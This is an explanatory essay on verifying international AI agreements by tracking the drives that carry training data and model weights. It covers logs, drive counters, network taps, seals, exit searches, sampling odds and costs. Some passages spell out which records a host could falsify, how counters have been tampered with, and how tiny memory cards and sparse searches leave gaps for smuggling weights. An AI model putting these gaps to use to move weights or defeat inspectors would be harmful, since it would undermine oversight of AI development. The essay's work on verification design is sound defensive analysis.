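If a courier brings a drive with new training problems to a site that follows the published rules for sensitive networks, the first record inspectors could check is the courier's receipt. FedRAMP's *Media Protection*, part of the US government's security rules for cloud services, requires organizations to stay accountable for drives in transit. NIST's *Reducing the Cybersecurity Risks of Portable Storage Media in OT Environments* (2025), written for factories and power plants, recommends that organizations use only drives they bought themselves and compare checksums after transport.

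The staff then enter the drive in a register of removable media. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Guidelines for media* (2026) requires government sites to keep such a register and verify it regularly. Next, the drive goes to an import station, a computer that scans the files before they reach the main system. If a file fails the scan, the station quarantines it until someone reviews it. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) say AI developers should also screen for text or images designed to corrupt a model trained on them, though they concede that no current method is reliable against a skilled attacker.

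Every transfer gets a log entry. According to the Australian Signals Directorate's *Guidelines for data transfers* (2026), the entry should ideally record who authorized the transfer, what moved, where it came from or went, when, why and how. Sites with secret systems have to verify the complete log at least once a month. The site in the one-year schedule for a model like Kimi K3 had only 33 shipments, so verifying a log like that would be easy, and an inspector could read the whole year's entries in an afternoon.

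Rules for data leaving a secret system are stricter. The current US checklist for SIPRNet, in STIG Viewer's *Classified Reproduction* (2026), bars computers from writing to removable media by default and allows only people on an approved list to transfer data. Under the Defense Security Service's *Checklist for NISP contractors connecting to DoD networks*, companies must record the size and subject of each document they copy, who copied it and for whom, and the serial number of the computer. Companies already keep this logbook knowing that government reviewers can ask to see it.

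In Australia, an authorized person also has to review and digitally sign all data before it leaves a secret system, and staff then search its text for keywords. A keyword search wouldn't help with model weights, which are numbers, so a reviewer at an AI site would have to rely on the size and format of the files.

A drive that has been inside the site usually stays there. Under the Australian rules, if a system with a higher classification can write to a drive, the drive takes on that classification. Hard drives and SSDs with secret data keep that classification even after wiping, so the site has to store or destroy them. At least one security-cleared person watches the destruction. For the most sensitive material, two people have to watch and sign a certificate.

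### What the equipment records

Drives and computers also keep records of their own. A modern SSD stores its serial number, its total hours of use, the number of times it has been switched on, and the amounts of data that computers have written to it and read from it. Drives that follow the common NVMe standard count data in units of 512,000 bytes. Writing DeepSeek-V4's 132 TB text corpus to an empty drive would therefore add

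132 × 10^12 ÷ 512,000 ≈ 258 million units

to the count of data written, and unloading the drive at the training site would add the same number to the count of data read. If the site's log says that a drive delivered 8 TB, but the drive's counters show that computers have read 140 TB from it, an inspector has something to ask about.

Each LTO tape cartridge has a small memory chip that records how much data has been written to and read from the tape, and the serial numbers of the last four drives that loaded it. If a cartridge had been in a drive that wasn't listed in the site's inventory, the chip would show that drive's serial number until four later loads had replaced it.

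Ordinary operating systems also log the serial number of each drive that someone plugs in. After Manning's leak, the Pentagon installed software that reported every write to removable media as it happened, along with every unauthorized attempt, according to FAS's *Agencies Boost Surveillance of Classified Networks* (2011).

None of these records shows what the data was. The counters would be the same for 132 TB of web pages and 132 TB of telescope recordings.

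### Which records a host could falsify

The rules for classified networks are meant to catch a disloyal employee, while a verifier worries that the employer is cheating. Two signatures on a certificate mean that one person could not have acted alone, but if the government runs the site, it employs both of them. It can also order the staff to rewrite the log. Each record is therefore only as good as the independent evidence an inspector can compare it with:

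| Record | Who could falsify it | What an inspector could compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Media register and transfer log | Site managers | The drives themselves and their serial numbers |
| Statements signed by two employees | Managers who instruct both | Separate interviews with each |
| Destruction certificate | Whoever signs it | The inspector's own observation |
| Counters in a drive | Someone who can alter its internal software | Sizes in the transfer log, other logs in the drive |
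| Connection logs | The computer's administrators | Counters in the drives |
| Courier receipts | A courier under state control | Records from the country at the other end |
| The verifier's own camera footage | Someone who tampers with the camera | Seals, and a second camera |

People have already tampered with drive counters for money. In early 2025, customers in several countries found that Seagate hard drives sold to them as new had been heavily used. Somebody had reset the standard counter of operating hours, but a second log on the drives still showed tens of thousands of hours. A state could probably tamper more thoroughly, especially with a drive manufacturer's help. But each time the drive was used, the state would have to make the counters agree with the transfer log, the connection logs and what the staff remembered.

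Baker and colleagues count staff interviews as a separate layer of verification because they can expose inconsistencies, though how well they work depends on how well staff lie.

Nuclear inspectors have caught a false record by comparing it with physical evidence. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated plutonium from spent fuel only once, in 1990. Inspectors took samples at the plant, and laboratory analysis showed that the country had done so several times. Plutonium changes with age in a way that nobody can falsify. Files don't, so a verifier of AI agreements would have to rely more on counting physical objects.

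The simplest count is a balance:

drives brought in − drives taken out − drives destroyed = drives on site

In the schedule for a model like Kimi K3, 29 hard drives arrive during the year and 15 leave. If the site started with none, sent out its data on drives that had come in earlier, and destroyed four, ten should be left. An inspector who finds only nine knows that one is missing and can identify it from the serial numbers. Even if the count is right, the inspector still has to check the serial numbers, because someone could have replaced a drive with another of the same model.

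Checking the drives inside the servers is a much bigger job. A standard Nvidia server with eight H100 chips has ten SSDs, so a site with 10,000 chips has about 12,500, not counting its shared storage. Most of them hold 3.84 TB each, enough for two copies of Kimi K3's weights. If 1 percent fail each year, the site has to dispose of 125 a year, nearly three times the number of drives in the whole shipping schedule. An agreement could adopt the rule for secret systems and require the site to shred the failed drives in front of an inspector. Australia limits the pieces to 9 millimeters.

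Honest mistakes would complicate the count. If the register is wrong about one drive in a thousand, an inspector will find about a dozen discrepancies among 12,500 drives at a compliant site. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, warns that an agreement could collapse if the verifier treated every technical fault as a violation, but that a cheater could pass off violations as faults if the verifier excused them all. Cankaya wants the parties to agree in advance on steps for investigating each anomaly. For drives, the steps might start with a recount and end with the host having to produce the missing drive or explain its loss.

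### What network taps cover

At a declared site with a wide-area link, the verifier would also want to monitor the cables. The design by Cankaya and colleagues does this with network taps, devices that compute a cryptographic hash of the traffic passing through a cable. The hash serves as a fingerprint because nobody can feasibly find different data that produces the same hash.

The site sends all its outside traffic through a gateway, which computes a hash for each group of data packets. The verifier receives only the hashes, and the host keeps a full copy of the traffic. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random and asks for the data behind them. The host feeds that data into an isolated checking facility, which confirms that it matches the hashes and then repeats the work that supposedly produced it. If the host declared that the traffic was an approved model's answers to customers,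 running the same model on the same questions should give the same answers. The weights of a secret model would not match the output of any declared work.

Neither side has to trust the other's computers. Glass splitters divide the light in the fiber so that both sides receive identical signals, so the host can check that the verifier gets only hashes, and the verifier can check that the hashes are correct. Both sides contribute to any random numbers the gateway needs, so neither can control the result. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. They have simulated it in software, but the hardware still needs testing.

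The design works only if nothing enters or leaves the site except through the gateway. Ensuring this would take physical monitoring, which Cankaya and colleagues leave to others. The gateway also does not prevent secret work inside the site.

Data carried on drives doesn't pass through the gateway, so at a site that moves all its data this way, network taps could only confirm that the cables were unused.

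### The size of the gap

Taps do not have to stop every last bit. According to MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), a study from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, a verifier can tolerate leaks of a few kilobits per second, because so little data is of hardly any use to a developer. Its example is a model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each. At 5 kilobits per second, the model would need

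70 × 10^9 × 8 ÷ 5,000 = 112 million seconds

to leave the site, or about three and a half years. The larger open models would take decades:

| Model | Size of weights | Time to leave at 5 kilobits per second | Copies on one 30 TB hard drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters | 70 GB | 3.5 years | 428 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 160 GB | 8 years | 187 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 865 GB | 44 years | 34 |
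| Kimi K3 | 1.56 TB | 79 years | 19 |

Filling the 30 TB drive at that rate would take about 1,500 years, but a person can carry it out of the building in a minute. A verifier that spent heavily on taps but left the doors unwatched would waste most of the money. MIRI calls a smuggled flash drive an obvious breach and relies on guards, cameras and inspections to prevent it.

### Fingerprinting the declared drives

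A site's declared drives could go through the same kind of system as its network traffic. Before a drive left, staff would connect it to a reading station next to the exit. The station would hash the contents, send the hashes to the verifier and seal the drive. Incoming drives would go through the station too, which suits a site that already scans them on arrival.

The process would not take long, since a fast SSD can deliver Kimi K3's weights in a little over two minutes. The host would have to keep a copy of everything that crossed the boundary. In the one-year schedule that is 379 TB, which would fit on two large SSDs. If a drive was encrypted, the station could hash the encrypted data while the host kept the key, as Cankaya and colleagues propose for encrypted network traffic.

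The verifier could then challenge the host about a drive as it would about a cable. If the host declared a shipment of logs, it would have to show that the hashed data was logs. The remaining problem is undeclared drives.

### Sealing, searching and filming

At a declared site, the agreement can forbid any unlisted drive, so an inspector who finds one has found a violation without having to decrypt the drive or guess its purpose. Customs officers don't have this advantage, because they see millions of legal drives.

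One way to enforce the list is to seal the server drive bays and unused ports. MIRI suggests embedding monitoring devices in clear resin mixed with reflective particles. The particles settle in a random pattern, which the verifier photographs. Anyone who opened the device would have to reproduce that pattern exactly to avoid detection. The same kind of seal could cover a drive bay. NIST mentions locks and epoxy for ports.

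Technicians at a training site often have to open servers, which would mean breaking any seals on them. At the failure rate of Meta's Llama 3 run, 10,000 chips would have nearly five unexpected interruptions a day. If one in five required breaking a seal, the verifier would need someone on site every day to watch the repair and apply a new seal. Cankaya recommends against relying on seals alone, since no one can yet guarantee that a capable state couldn't defeat them.

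Searches at the exits are the most direct remedy. Thiergart and colleagues would already require every entrance and exit of the protected area to have a small chamber with two interlocking doors to control passage. If 200 people leave once a day and each search takes two minutes, the searches take less than seven hours of a guard's time a day. But the searches would be hard to make thorough, because memory cards smaller than a fingernail now hold 2 TB, more than enough for Kimi K3's weights. Guards would need good scanners, and employees would have to accept searches that few workplaces impose.

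It may be easier to stop the copying. Someone taking out the weights would first have to connect a drive, through a working port, to a computer that has access to them. Copying Kimi K3's weights at 150 MB/s would then take nearly three hours. Blocked ports, a rule that two people must always be present, and software that reports every write would all help against an individual employee, but they would help against the host only if the verifier could check them independently.

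Cameras at the loading dock, the exits and the room where the site stores its drives would help the verifier check the site's records of those drives. For example, footage could show that two people took six drives into the shredding room when the certificate lists seven, though it couldn't show what was on them. Most of the footage would show nothing happening, so inspectors would probably watch only the minutes around each recorded door opening, plus some randomly chosen hours.

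### How many servers to check

Nobody can open every server at every visit, so inspectors would choose some at random. If a fraction *p* of the servers has something wrong with it, such as an unlisted drive, and the inspectors check *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one bad server is

1 − (1 − p)^n

Each check misses with probability 1 − *p*, so all *n* miss with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. If 1 percent of servers have an unlisted drive and the inspectors check 300, the chance of finding one is

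1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.951

or about 95 percent. The formula assumes that every check finds whatever is there. It doesn't contain the total number of servers, so 300 checks give nearly the same assurance at a site with 100,000 servers as at one with 10,000. At a site with only 1,250, where 300 checks cover almost a quarter of the total, the true chance is slightly higher, about 97 percent.

Random checks work well against large-scale cheating, but a single drive can hold all the weights. If only one of the 1,250 servers has an unlisted drive, checking 300 at random has a 24 percent chance of finding it. Twelve monthly inspections would raise the chance to 96 percent, provided the drive stayed in place all year.

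Randomly searching some of the people who leave a site is more likely to catch repeated smuggling than a single trip. If guards search a random 5 percent of people leaving, they have a 95 percent chance of catching at least one trip by someone who carries gradients out every day for 60 days so that several sites can train one model together. They have a 5 percent chance of catching someone who carries the final weights out once. Rules against multi-site training could therefore rely on random searches, but a rule that confines weights to a few data centers would require searching everyone.

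A 5 percent chance of detection might still deter some cheaters. Cankaya assumes that a state in an agreement wants to keep its cheating secret, and that it won't cheat if the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from being caught exceeds what it expects to gain. At 5 percent, the loss would have to be more than 20 times the gain. That might be true for a minor advantage, but probably not for a model that a government believed would decide a war.

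### Cost

Counting drives is quick because most of the SSDs in a typical AI server sit in bays at the front, where an inspector can read their labels without switching anything off. Looking inside the servers takes longer. Ten teams spending 15 minutes on each of 300 servers would need seven and a half hours. If the whole training run had to stop for that long, 10,000 chips at $2 an hour each would lose $150,000 of computing time. The site could avoid most of that loss by taking out a few servers at a time and running spares in their place.

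Taking equipment apart to look for hidden parts is far more expensive. MIRI puts the price of a rack of current Nvidia chips at $4 million and notes that tearing down ten racks would disassemble or destroy tens of millions of dollars' worth of hardware. Checking ten racks would give less than a 10 percent chance of finding a problem that affects one rack in a hundred, according to the sampling formula. Inspectors might do this occasionally as a deterrent, but it isn't a practical way to search for drives.

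Guards are likely to cost more than equipment over time. Keeping one post staffed day and night takes about five people, so a site with a main entrance, a loading dock and a storage room would need 15 guards, plus the inspectors who supervise repairs. This is affordable for a cluster that costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Cankaya hopes to keep the total cost of verification below 10 percent of the price of the monitored hardware, and ideally below 1 percent.

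### The host's secrets

Governments are more likely to object to the inspectors than to the cost of inspections. An inspector who can read a drive to check whether it holds weights can also steal the weights. Someone walking through the building may see how the host connects its chips or which customers it serves, and some sites do military work. The fear of spying is reasonable, since American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military.

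Cankaya's system is designed for a host and a verifier who don't trust each other. The verifier's questions and the host's data go into a small group of computers in the host's building, one supplied by the host, one by the verifier and one by a third party. An answer is released only if all the computers produce the same one, and it contains little more than whether the data passed. Researchers have built similar systems for nuclear warheads, in which a computer analyzes a weapon's radiation and shows inspectors only the verdict. A fingerprinting station for drives could send its data to the same computers, so no inspector would have to read a drive.

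When inspectors search the building, the host could insist on escorts and on teams from several countries who watch one another. Thiergart and colleagues would require an escort for anyone without the highest clearance, which would include every foreign inspector. But escorts and covered screens take time to arrange, and the longer inspectors wait after arriving to look inside, the less of a surprise the inspection is.

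The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with such delays by letting inspectors monitor the exits. If one member demands an inspection of another's site, the host can negotiate for several days over what the inspectors may see, but the inspectors can check vehicles that leave in the meantime. The convention exempts people on foot and private cars. That exemption makes sense for chemical weapons, which come with tanks and drums, but an AI agreement that copied it would let someone carry the weights out in a pocket. States have also been reluctant to request these inspections, and none did in the convention's first 28 years.

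### Checking the chips as well as the drives

If the agreement limits training, the verifier can also detect violations without catching a drive. Baker and colleagues propose sensors, such as power meters, that estimate the total work a site's chips have done. The verifier would compare this estimate with the work the host declared. A 60-day run on 10,000 H100s would use about 17 gigawatt-hours of electricity, which the host would have to explain even if inspectors never saw the data enter or leave. The host could claim that the chips were doing permitted work, so the verifier would also have to rerun samples of that work. Baker and colleagues say these methods still need research.

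Meters don't help when the host trained the model legally and the agreement forbids only copying it to another site, because copying 1.56 TB takes minutes and very little electricity. The verifier's best available checks are then the list of drives and the guards at the door.
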